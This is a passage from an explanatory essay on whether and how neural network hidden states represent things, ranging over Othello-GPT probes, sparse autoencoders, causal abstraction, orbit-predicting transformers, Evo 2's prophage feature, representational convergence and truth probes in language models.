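These results are much stronger evidence than a drop in the model's performance when someone disturbs its hidden states. The model's predictions changed to the particular moves that the new board would allow, even for some boards that no legal game could reach. This is hard to explain unless the model uses those hidden states to keep track of the board.

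The model may not use its representation of the board for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first had the whole board right and which first had the legal moves right. From about move 30, the legal moves were often right at an earlier layer. When the board is nearly full, most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may be able to find them without working out every disc. Yet changing the model's representation of the board late in the game still produced the expected moves, with an average of 0.112 errors. They suggest that the model has several ways of reaching the same answer.

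The finding has held up in later work. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello and reports evidence it considers more direct that they learn the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account as two steps: the model updates its board state, then computes the legal moves from it. This account is a simplification, given what happens late in the game.

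High accuracy can also be misleading if the task is easy. Someone who recorded each Othello disc in the colour it was played, ignoring all later flips, would still get many squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used this as a baseline for Othello-GPT. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe was right 99% of the time and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so the hidden states must reflect the flips as well as the moves.

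### Splitting hidden states into sparse features

Nanda and colleagues could find the linear representation only because they thought of trying "mine" and "yours". With a probe, researchers have to choose the property first. A sparse autoencoder, which MacMillan and Ouellette used to find patterns in GraphCast, doesn't need labels. Researchers hope that each pattern, or sparse feature, will correspond to one concept people can understand, as *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of Othello-GPT, explains.

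A training program chooses the patterns so that a few of them can reproduce each hidden state as closely as possible. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each pattern and try to work out what it responds to. This can reveal things that nobody would have thought to probe for.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method relies on theoretical assumptions, namely that a network uses only a few features at a time and combines them by addition. Some popular versions keep only the most active patterns, or ignore any below a threshold, which assumes that features are rarely both weak and important. If a network doesn't fit these assumptions, the autoencoder will still produce patterns, but they may not be the ones the network uses.

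This can happen even in network B. Suppose that in every input, either x₁ or x₂ is 0 and the other is positive. The input (3, 0) gives the hidden state (s, d) = (3, 3), and (0, 3) gives (3, −3). An autoencoder that can use only one pattern at a time will learn the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which correspond exactly to x₁ and x₂. It separates them because of how x₁ and x₂ occur in the inputs. B doesn't use the distinction, since its output depends on both patterns in exactly the same way. Removing the x₁ pattern from (3, 3) changes the output from 3 to 0, but this doesn't show that B keeps track of the two numbers separately, because removing the x₂ pattern from (3, −3) has the same effect.

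Another difficulty is that the patterns depend on choices the researchers make. When the autoencoder is set to learn more patterns, one pattern often splits into several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. A pattern for cyclones might become one for Atlantic cyclones and another for Pacific ones. Liu and colleagues found with GraphCast that retraining the autoencoder from a different starting point can also change the individual patterns.

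Williams and colleagues argue that feature splitting is a serious problem only if there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level. Different divisions of a network may likewise suit different purposes, such as controlling its output or understanding how it handles new cases.

This is a good answer when the divisions are compatible. An Atlantic cyclone is still a cyclone, so both descriptions can be true. It is less helpful when two descriptions differ on what counts as an error. If pattern 3243 in GraphCast means "cyclone", its activity around other rotating air is a mistake, but if it means "rotating air", that activity is correct. Both descriptions may be useful to researchers, but they can't both be right about whether the network has made a mistake.

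### When the mapping does the work

Interventions are supposed to show what a network uses, but to change a network's "board", a researcher first has to decide which hidden states correspond to which squares. A framework called causal abstraction makes this step explicit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's inner workings. The framework compares a network with an algorithm, a series of steps that someone can write down. A mapping pairs parts of the network's hidden state with the quantities that the algorithm stores. If changing one of these parts always has the same effect as changing the matching quantity, the algorithm is a good description of the network.

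If a story names Juana and then Kristi, and ends with Kristi giving a mango to someone, a language model should continue it with "Juana". One simple algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If a researcher replaces the result of that check with the result from a story in which the giver is named first, the algorithm outputs "Kristi" instead. The researcher then makes the matching change to the language model's hidden state and sees whether the model also outputs "Kristi". The share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output measures how well they match.

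Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if researchers may use any mapping. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it. The most important assumption is that each hidden state preserves everything about the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the input from the hidden state, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and substitute a hidden state that makes the network produce that output. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that for each output every layer has a hidden state that produces it, that the network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in order, and that the network performs the task correctly.

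The experiments by Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task. They tested the name-giving algorithm on Pythia, a family of language models. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched untrained models with random weights in 100% of swaps. It also matched the two smallest trained models, though neither had learned to pick the right name. An untrained network contains no procedure for picking the right name, so the mapping must have supplied it.

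Sutter and colleagues' mapping matched the algorithm much less often on names that were not in its training data. A mapping that has only memorised how to produce the right answer for certain names should fail on others, so testing on new cases excludes some of the worst matches. They also found that simpler mappings worked better as the model's training progressed, and that a linear mapping came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model.

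Restricting the mapping to linear ones seems natural, because each layer of a network starts by computing weighted sums, so the next layer could extract in one step whatever a linear probe can. This restriction would miss information stored non-linearly, as some appears to be. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

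Even a linear mapping leaves some ambiguity. An algorithm that stores x₁ and x₂ and then adds them describes A perfectly. It also matches B if we map x₁ to (s + d)/2 and x₂ to (s − d)/2. Suppose the input is (3, 1) and we replace x₁ with 7 from another input. The algorithm outputs 7 + 1 = 8. In B, the same replacement changes (s, d) from (4, 2) to (8, 6), and B also outputs 8. The outputs match for every other swap too, so B passes the test for storing the two numbers and adding them later, although it has already added them by that layer.

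A is also more like B than it first seemed. If x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 1, A's output stays the same, so A's output, like B's, doesn't depend on the difference between its inputs. The two networks differ only in whether a single hidden state carries the sum. Someone who thinks individual units are special can say that B represents the sum and A doesn't yet, but someone who accepts any linear combination of units has to say that their hidden layers represent the same things.

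This doesn't make every claim about hidden states arbitrary. For Othello-GPT, the mapping was linear, adding one vector was enough to change a disc, and the probes did far worse on an untrained copy. If the mapping had solved the task by itself, the probes would have done about equally well on the trained and untrained networks. Interventions need this kind of comparison as much as probes do, and some researchers have adapted control tasks for them.

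### What would count as a mistake

To say that a hidden state misrepresents something, researchers need a standard that it fails to meet. The standard could come from what the training program rewarded, what the designers intended or what users want now.

These standards can conflict. Li and colleagues also trained a copy of Othello-GPT on championship games. Training rewarded it for predicting the experts' moves, Li and colleagues wanted to see whether it would produce legal moves, and a player asking it for advice would want good ones. If it predicts a legal but disastrous move that an expert really played, it meets the first two standards but not the player's. Its hidden board may still be correct for every disc, so a bad output doesn't by itself show that a hidden state is wrong.

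In GraphCast, the training objective and the users' purpose can conflict more directly. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 40 metres per second to the town it hits and none to the other. If GraphCast predicts 40 for one town and 0 for the other, it is right half the time and wrong by 40 in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 800. If it predicts 20 for both, it is always wrong by 20, and its average squared error is 400. Training therefore rewards a forecast that can't come true in either town. A hidden state that represented a half-strength storm over each town would serve the training objective, but a forecaster who needed to know the storm's strength could reasonably call it a mistake.

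On theories like Shea's, the standard has to come from something that helps explain why the system has the state. This favours the training objective, because training shaped the hidden states of all these networks, usually before they had users. The designers' aim counts too, but it seldom covers a particular hidden state, and it didn't for ElemNet.

Network B illustrates how training could set a standard. If damage made s equal 5 for the input (3, 1), B would give the wrong sum, and training would have corrected that error. But as long as the output gives d no weight, training can't change how B computes d. If d were 0 instead of 2, someone using the probe would get the wrong number, but it would be odd to say that B had made a mistake.

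A network may have more than one training objective, however. BERT first learned to fill in missing words, and in Harding's example engineers then train it to judge grammar. A hidden state could serve one of these tasks well and the other badly. Language models also perform tasks that nobody trained them for, from instructions or a few examples. Harding avoids the problem by letting the researcher specify the task, so a state represents or misrepresents something only relative to that task. This works well for explaining why a model fails a particular test. But it makes what the state represents depend partly on the researcher, whereas the question was what it represents for the network.

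Another option is to drop the misrepresentation requirement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has conditions close to Harding's for information and use but none for misrepresentation. It argues that whether a state represents or misrepresents something doesn't, on its own, explain why a system succeeds or fails. Dropping the requirement makes representations easier to find, but without some notion of error it is hard to say why pattern 3243 should mean "cyclone" and not "cyclone or rotating air", which is the disjunction problem again.

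*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* raises a more basic doubt about whether training can give a state the function of representing anything. Even if it can, a network learns from texts, photographs and records that people made, so its states might represent those records rather than the world. GraphCast, for example, learned from reconstructions of past weather. If a reconstruction always placed storms near a certain island 100 kilometres too far west, GraphCast would probably learn to do the same. Its hidden states would then be inaccurate if they represented the storms, but accurate if they represented the reconstruction. No experiment on the network could show which they represented, because the network would behave the same way in either case.

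This hardly matters for Othello-GPT, which makes Othello an unusually favourable case. A program generated the random games, and there was no physical board for the records to misdescribe. The rules and the list of earlier moves determine which moves are legal, so there is little room for the records to differ from the game.

### What would settle it

MacMillan and Ouellette's experiments supply part of the evidence that pattern 3243 represents cyclones for GraphCast. But a pattern that represents rotating air could have given the same results, because cyclones consist of rotating air.

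The most useful experiments would test whether the pattern represents cyclones or rotating air. Researchers could collect past cases in which the pattern was active and air rotated strongly in the right latitudes, but no cyclone formed. They could then weaken the pattern, check that other patterns and probes stayed roughly the same, and rerun the forecasts. If the forecasts usually improved, the pattern had been signalling cyclones that weren't there. If they got worse, GraphCast was probably using the pattern to track rotating air, and the pattern had been accurate. Researchers would also need to get the same result with autoencoders trained from other starting points.

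A similar test would work for Othello. So far, the interventions have mostly put errors into the hidden board and shown that the model's predictions follow them. That satisfies Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version of the misrepresentation criterion, which is met if inserting information makes a network mistake its input for something else. Harding's test instead corrects an existing error. The championship version of Othello-GPT predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time, so there are many cases to examine. Researchers could find the ones where the probe reports a disc in the wrong colour, correct that disc in the hidden state and see whether the next prediction is legal. If it usually is, the model had misrepresented the board. If the predictions don't change, either the probe was mistaken or the model was choosing its moves in some other way.

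Improvement is harder to define in the weather experiment than in the Othello one, where the rules settle which moves are legal. A forecast's average squared error can fall while the forecast becomes less useful to someone who needs to know how hard a storm will hit. Researchers would have to decide before running the test whether improvement means lower error or greater usefulness to that person.

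## Can hidden states be read as findings about the world?

Suppose a planet moves around a star in a circle of radius 1, in units where the strength of the star's gravity, GM, is also 1. The planet is at (1, 0), and an astronomer wants to predict where it will be 0.2 units of time later. One method is to continue the circle. The planet moves 0.2 radians around the circle in that time, so it will be at (cos 0.2, sin 0.2), which is (0.98007, 0.19867).

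The other method is to work out the pull of the star. The astronomer takes the planet's last two positions and applies the rule

next = 2 × current − previous + 0.04 × acceleration

where 0.04 is the square of the time step. The previous position was (0.98007, −0.19867), and the star gives the planet an acceleration of (−1, 0). The next position is therefore (0.97993, 0.19867).

The two predictions differ by just 0.00014, but only the second method computes a force. If the star's mass suddenly doubled, the second method would predict (0.93993, 0.19867), while the first would still predict a point on the original circle.

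A network that predicts orbits accurately might use either method, and which one it uses affects whether its hidden states can be read as findings about the world. An astronomer who had never heard of gravity might get the idea from hidden states that carried the force, but hidden states that carried only the circle's centre and radius would just describe the orbit. A probe won't always distinguish the two methods. On this circle, the acceleration is always the position with its signs reversed, so a linear probe would find "the force" in any network that stored the position. Researchers need orbits of different sizes and shapes to tell the methods apart.

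### A network trained on simulated planets

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained them by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn the force behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict the next bin. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

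To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, they devised what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read the hidden states. It tests how the network generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. The simplest version uses a counter on a line of five squares, which starts on the first square and can move left, move right or stay put. A network first learns to predict the next move, and the test then has six steps:

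1. Choose the state that the network is supposed to have learned, which here is the counter's position.
2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Train a copy of the network on 100 sequences of moves, each labelled according to where the counter ends up.
4. Use the copy to label new sequences.
5. Repeat this 100 times with new random labels, starting from the original network each time.
6. Check whether sequences that end on the same square get the same label, and whether sequences that end on different squares get labels that vary independently.

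"Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square, so a network that keeps track of the counter should give them the same label. The second check is necessary because a network that gave every sequence the same label would pass the first.

For the planets, the state consists of their relative positions, velocities and masses. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets from simple functions of this state, trained a copy of the network on each, and compared the copies with a reference model that received the state directly. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and often gave different answers for orbits whose states were very similar.

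They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could work out the size of the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in a larger test by including two true values from every test system in the training data.

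They then applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the network's force predictions for five random samples of solar systems. The search returned five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. For the reference model, the search returned Newton's law every time.

The results show that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without having anything like Newton's law available for a new task. The strange formulas don't mean that the network contained five laws of gravity, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and it will return an odd one if the predictions follow no simple law.

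### The counter and the Othello board

Vafa and colleagues ran the same test on several kinds of network trained on the counter or on Othello. The trained networks' top predictions were always legal moves for the counter and were legal about 90% of the time for Othello. The untrained networks learned the labelling tasks from scratch. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than chance.

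| Network | Counter: same state, same label | Counter: different states kept apart | Othello: same board, same label | Othello: different boards kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training helped the LSTM a good deal with the counter. After training on 20 million Othello games, the transformer was no better than before at treating identical boards alike, and it was worse at distinguishing different boards.

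These results are compatible with the experiments on Othello-GPT, in which changing the hidden board changed the predicted moves. Those experiments tested whether a network uses the board to predict moves, while these tested whether it relies on the board when learning something else, and a network could do the first without the second.

The boards the networks confused often allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the whole board, it frequently got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. They suggest that the networks recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, so part of the confusion may come from ordinary generalisation between similar boards. Still, networks that scored higher on the test were also better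 at learning new facts about the board, such as which player had more discs.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the planet network to find out why it had failed. Dividing space into bins had removed information about which bins were adjacent, so the network had to learn this from the data. A linear probe for the bins' positions had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect map. The bins cover 100 astronomical units, so the typical error was about 11 units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

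Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't compute distances, and so can't compute forces. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because the network predicted positions far more accurately than its linear map would allow. It must have held much of the information in a form the probe missed.

They made three changes. First, they replaced the bins with exact coordinates, so the network no longer had to learn a map. Using fewer bins also helped. In a simpler test on waves, doubling the number of bins multiplied the map's error (1 − R²) by about 2.5, while doubling the data cut it by slightly more than half.

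With exact coordinates, however, small errors built up from one prediction to the next until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. The second change, adding random noise to the past positions during training, taught the network to recover from these errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best network with bins.

The third change limited how many past positions the network received as input. Liu and colleagues trained networks on elliptical orbits of many sizes and shapes, with GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2, as in the circle example. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for geometric properties of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes.

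| Past positions available | Best R² for the ellipse | Best R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 past positions, the network apparently fitted an ellipse to them and continued it, as Kepler might have done, whereas with two it apparently computed a force. An R² of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it may seem. A planet's position and the shape of its orbit together determine the force, so a network that encodes either the orbit or the force will partly reveal the other.

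These results come from probes, and Liu and colleagues don't report changing the force inside the network to see whether the prediction moved. For the circle, doubling the force in the hidden state should move the first coordinate of the prediction from about 0.980 to about 0.940. If it didn't, the hidden state would contain the force, but the network wouldn't be using it in Newton's way.

If the probe results are correct, the same kind of data produced two different sets of hidden states, depending on the context length the engineers chose. Both sets correspond to something true, because planets do move in ellipses and a force does make them move that way. But a researcher who had only the hidden states could not tell which fact explains the other.

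Comparing the networks' accuracy wouldn't have helped either, because the networks with longer contexts made smaller errors but encoded the force less precisely. Their errors were smaller because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two.

Limiting the context is the kind of design constraint that Kieval thinks can tie hidden states to the structure of the target. Liu and colleagues limited it to two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. In both cases, researchers used physics they already knew to recover physics from a network. The result is still useful if it goes beyond the physics they started with, as a law of gravitation goes beyond the general laws of motion.

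### Viruses in bacterial DNA

Biology has a more encouraging example. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes Evo 2, a network developed at the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and trained to predict DNA sequences. The team trained its largest version on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, with no labels showing where genes or other features were. With help from the AI company Goodfire, they then trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the network's layers and compared the resulting patterns with known biological features. Some patterns matched the boundaries between the parts of a gene, and others matched places where proteins bind to DNA.

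One pattern, number 19746, matched prophages, which are stretches of DNA that a virus has inserted into a bacterium's own DNA. Prophages are hard to find because they mutate quickly, lose genes and exchange DNA with their hosts. In a common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, the pattern is active on known prophages, but also on short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store from past infections. Those pieces are not prophages, so "DNA from a virus" might describe the pattern better.

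*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the pattern on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. The pattern marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After its signals were grouped and filtered, it scored an average of 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's hidden states with labelled examples scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79.

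Lindsey and colleagues could check the pattern against verified prophages, a standard that didn't depend on Evo 2 or on the pattern's name. With ElemNet, by contrast, chemists judged the network's groupings by looking at plots they had coloured themselves. The check against verified prophages also measured the pattern's success rate and showed that the name "prophage pattern" fits some genomes better than others. A biologist can therefore use the pattern, with some caution, to look for prophages, although better tools exist.

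Goodfire reports a case that is closer to discovery than this test of a known category. The company Prima Mente had trained a network to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA in blood. Goodfire's researchers found that the network relied mainly on patterns in the lengths of the DNA fragments. They used this finding to build a much simpler classifier, which worked better on an independent group of patients than the types of biomarker that earlier studies had reported.

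The new patients mattered because the fragment lengths in the original samples might have reflected something other than the disease, such as how a clinic had stored the blood. Other researchers can also use the simpler classifier to test the claim about fragment lengths without the network. The result is a finding about a marker and doesn't explain why the disease would go with different lengths.

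A world-directed reading doesn't require the network to use the information, either. A protein language model is a network trained on amino acid sequences, and its attention weights determine how much each position in a sequence draws on every other. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, cites a finding that up to 63% of a model's strongest attention weights link amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review warns that this doesn't prove the model uses the protein's structure to make predictions.

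The warning matters to anyone who wants to know how the model works. But a biologist who wants to know how a protein folds can still use the match, as botanists use tree rings, if it also holds for proteins whose structures weren't used to find it. People can therefore learn about the world from a hidden state even if intervening on it has no effect, and a successful intervention doesn't guarantee that they will.

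### When networks agree with each other

Checks against verified prophages or new patients are expensive, and for many hidden states nobody knows what to check. It would be convenient if agreement between networks could replace these checks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks improve, their hidden states are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

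The evidence comes from comparing networks that handle different kinds of data. Researchers take a set of captioned pictures, run the pictures through a vision network and the captions through a language model, and record the hidden states. Because the two networks may have different numbers of units, researchers compare their states indirectly. For each network, they calculate how similar the hidden states are for every pair of inputs. The resulting table is called a kernel, and two networks are aligned if their kernels are similar.

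One common measure looks only at nearest neighbours. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) gives it as

alignment = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)| / k

where n is the number of items, and Nₖ(i) and N′ₖ(i) are the k items most similar to item i in each network. Suppose there are four pictures, of a cat, a dog, a car and a bus, and k is 1. The vision network pairs the cat with the dog and the car with the bus. The language model does the same, except that the caption for the bus mentions a dog waiting at the stop, so it puts the bus closest to the dog. The networks agree on three nearest neighbours out of four, and the score is 0.75.

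Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare the whole table. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks tend to score higher on such measures even when their hidden states are unrelated. One reason is that wider networks have more numbers in each hidden state, and when there are few pictures, chance similarities push the score up. The other is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could score high by chance.

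Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the data so the captions no longer matched the pictures. They recalculated the best match for many shuffles and found a threshold that scores would seldom exceed by chance. The corrected score is (observed − threshold)/(1 − threshold), or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

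They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correction lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as networks get better, their representations become more similar in which items are close together, but not in how far apart items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things.

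Even this weaker claim is disputed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the trend was much weaker with a million pictures than with the 1,024 in the original test. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that this is at least partly an effect of scale. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of a thousand pictures but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. They also found that the trend in centred kernel alignment could remain after the correction when they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, so networks may still be converging in overall structure. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) reported that the original trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, though vision and language networks still agree far less than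 two networks of the same kind.

Landau and Keren argue that even perfect alignment wouldn't determine what the hidden states represent. Suppose that both networks put a picture of a husky in snow close to a wolf in snow and far from a poodle on a sofa. They may be grouping by animal or by background, and the captions mention both. The kernels are the same in either case, so this is another instance of the disjunction problem.

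Landau and Keren distinguish two readings of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis. The modest reading is that networks converge on a similar statistical model of whatever produces their data. The stronger reading, which Huh and colleagues encourage by comparing their idea to a form of scientific realism, is that networks are uncovering the structure of reality itself. Landau and Keren think the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim than the stronger reading, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

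The orbit networks support their caution. Two networks with access to 100 past positions would probably have very similar hidden states, since both would encode the geometry of ellipses. That similarity would reflect the networks' shared design as well as the planets, and it would be no evidence that planets move without forces. Vision and language networks differ more in design, but both reflect human choices as well as reality, because people took the pictures, wrote the captions, and decided what was worth showing or mentioning.

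Landau and Keren don't conclude that the hypothesis is false. They say its defenders need to identify which parts of a network carry content and find out how those parts contribute to success and failure on particular tasks. That would turn a comparison of whole networks into the kind of experiment researchers have done on Othello-GPT.

### Networks as models of the visual brain

Neuroscientists compare networks with brains in much the same way, and some extend the Platonic hypothesis to brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains and networks both approach an ideal representation of reality, then whatever makes networks converge should also bring them closer to brains.

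In representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, researchers show the same pictures to a person and a network. For each pair of pictures, they measure how much the responses differ within a brain area and within a layer of the network. They then check whether the pairs that differ most in the brain also differ most in the network. The method avoids matching cells with units, which would be hopeless when a brain area has many more cells than the layer has units.

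A high score shows that the two systems treat the same pictures as alike, but not that they do so for the same reason. Suppose the pictures are of a furry cat, a furry dog and a shiny car. A brain area that sorts by shape will put the cat near the dog and far from the car, and so will a network that sorts by texture, so the match can be perfect. If the researchers add a hairless cat, the brain area will put it near the other cat, while the network may put it nearer the car.

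The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made this sort of objection in 2022. They argued that most of the data used to compare networks with brains doesn't test which features are responsible for a match, and that networks with high scores fail to reproduce many results from experiments on human vision. They want researchers to change one feature at a time, as psychologists do, and compare how people and networks respond.

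The scores also depend on how researchers calculate them. Gröger and colleagues note that the choice of similarity measure can change which networks look most like the brain, and that fitting a model with many dimensions to brain recordings can inflate its score. Although a high score doesn't establish much, a low score can still rule a model out, because a network whose layers group pictures quite differently from the visual cortex is a poor model of how the cortex groups them.

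Decoding has similar limits. A probe that identifies objects from both a brain area and a network's layer shows that information about the objects is usable in both, which is only level 2 on the scale Baker and colleagues propose.

A vision network that serves as a model of the brain can be judged both by whether it represents its input correctly and by whether it matches human vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. If a hidden state represents one line as longer, it misrepresents the picture. But most people make the same mistake, so the network is accurate on this point as a model of human vision, and a network that judged the lines correctly would be a worse model.

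When the target is the brain, a finding about the network's layers counts as a discovery about the brain only if somebody tests it on brains. If researchers found that a layer computed the outline of an object before its colour, they could look for the same order in recordings from the visual cortex. A match would be a result about vision, and the network would have helped them decide where to look.

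### From a hidden state to a claim about storms

Nobody yet knows how Google DeepMind's newer hurricane model predicts a storm's strength from such coarse data. Suppose researchers found a pattern in its hidden states that became active a day before storms weakened and seemed to track the presence of dry air a few hundred kilometres from the centre. They could test whether the network uses this pattern by changing it and rerunning the forecast. To learn about hurricanes, they would have to make a claim about the air, not the network, such as that dry air at that distance weakens a storm within a day.

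They would then need measurements that were not used to train the network or find the pattern, such as aircraft readings from later seasons. They could not rely on the reconstructed weather data used in training, because the network may reproduce errors in that data. Even a good match would not show whether the dry air weakens the storm or only accompanies something else that does. The same uncertainty applies to fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease.

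Finding the same pattern in other networks would be less important. Several networks might contain it because they all learned it from the same records. The claim about dry air could also be true even if other networks lacked the pattern, just as planets obey a law of gravitation whether or not a network with a long context encodes the force precisely.

Until a reading has been tested by measurement, the success rate of similar readings is the best guide to how seriously to take it. Lindsey and colleagues provide such a record for bacterial DNA. In the 80 genomes they scanned, they found 305 regions that at least two of the models they compared had marked as viral but that were not on the list of verified prophages. They examined the genes in each region by hand and judged 22 (7%) to be likely viruses and another 92 (30%) to be possible ones. Many of the others contained different kinds of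 DNA that move between bacteria. Biologists can use these rates to decide whether the next such region is worth a closer look, and meteorologists could keep a similar record for patterns in weather networks.

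## Do inner representations in language models amount to beliefs?

Othello-GPT tracks the discs on a board and uses their positions to predict legal moves, but it would be odd to say that it believes there is a black disc on E3. Chatbots such as Claude are a harder case, because they can discuss where a disc is, draw conclusions from its position and lie about it if asked.

Suppose Ann believes that it is raining. If she looks outside and sees sunshine, she should give up the belief, though she could go on imagining rain. Her belief also combines with her other beliefs and her desires. It leads her to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, and to leave it at home if she wants to cool off. The belief also guides her in different tasks, such as driving, hanging out the washing and answering a friend who asks about the weather. A state can carry information about rain and affect behaviour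 without having all of these features.

Philosophers give these features different weight. Decision theorists infer a person's beliefs and desires together from their choices. Donald Davidson held that we can interpret someone's words and actions only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and coherent. On these accounts, a belief doesn't have to correspond to any particular state in the head.

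Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that such methods don't work well for language models. An economist can measure Ann's confidence that it will rain by paying her according to the Brier score. If she states a probability x of rain, she receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. She earns the most on average by stating her real confidence. For example, if she is 70% confident, saying 0.7 earns her 79 cents on average, while saying 1 earns her 70 cents. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change any of a model's hidden states, which they can't do with Ann. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model for something that marks statements as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

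Some sceptics think this search is hopeless because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people still came to track the truth about many things. This reply shows that a model could have beliefs, without showing that any model does.

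### Testing the truth probes

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model ought to know.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together, so that it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true, and rephrasing a statement makes no difference.
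- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write.

Accuracy and use are close to Harding's criteria of information and use, while coherence and uniformity are specific to belief.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a model's hidden states, and relied on accuracy alone to evaluate them. The probes did well on statements such as "Penguins can fly", but none of the statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (guessing would score about 50%), even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

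A probe that only detected which words usually go together would fail on negated statements. It would label both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true, because the same words appear in both. On equal numbers of plain and negated statements, it would score 50% however well it did on the plain ones. Researchers can easily add negations to their tests, but other properties that coincide with truth are harder to rule out. Researchers have to test probes on settled facts, and most settled facts are also widely believed and easy to check online.

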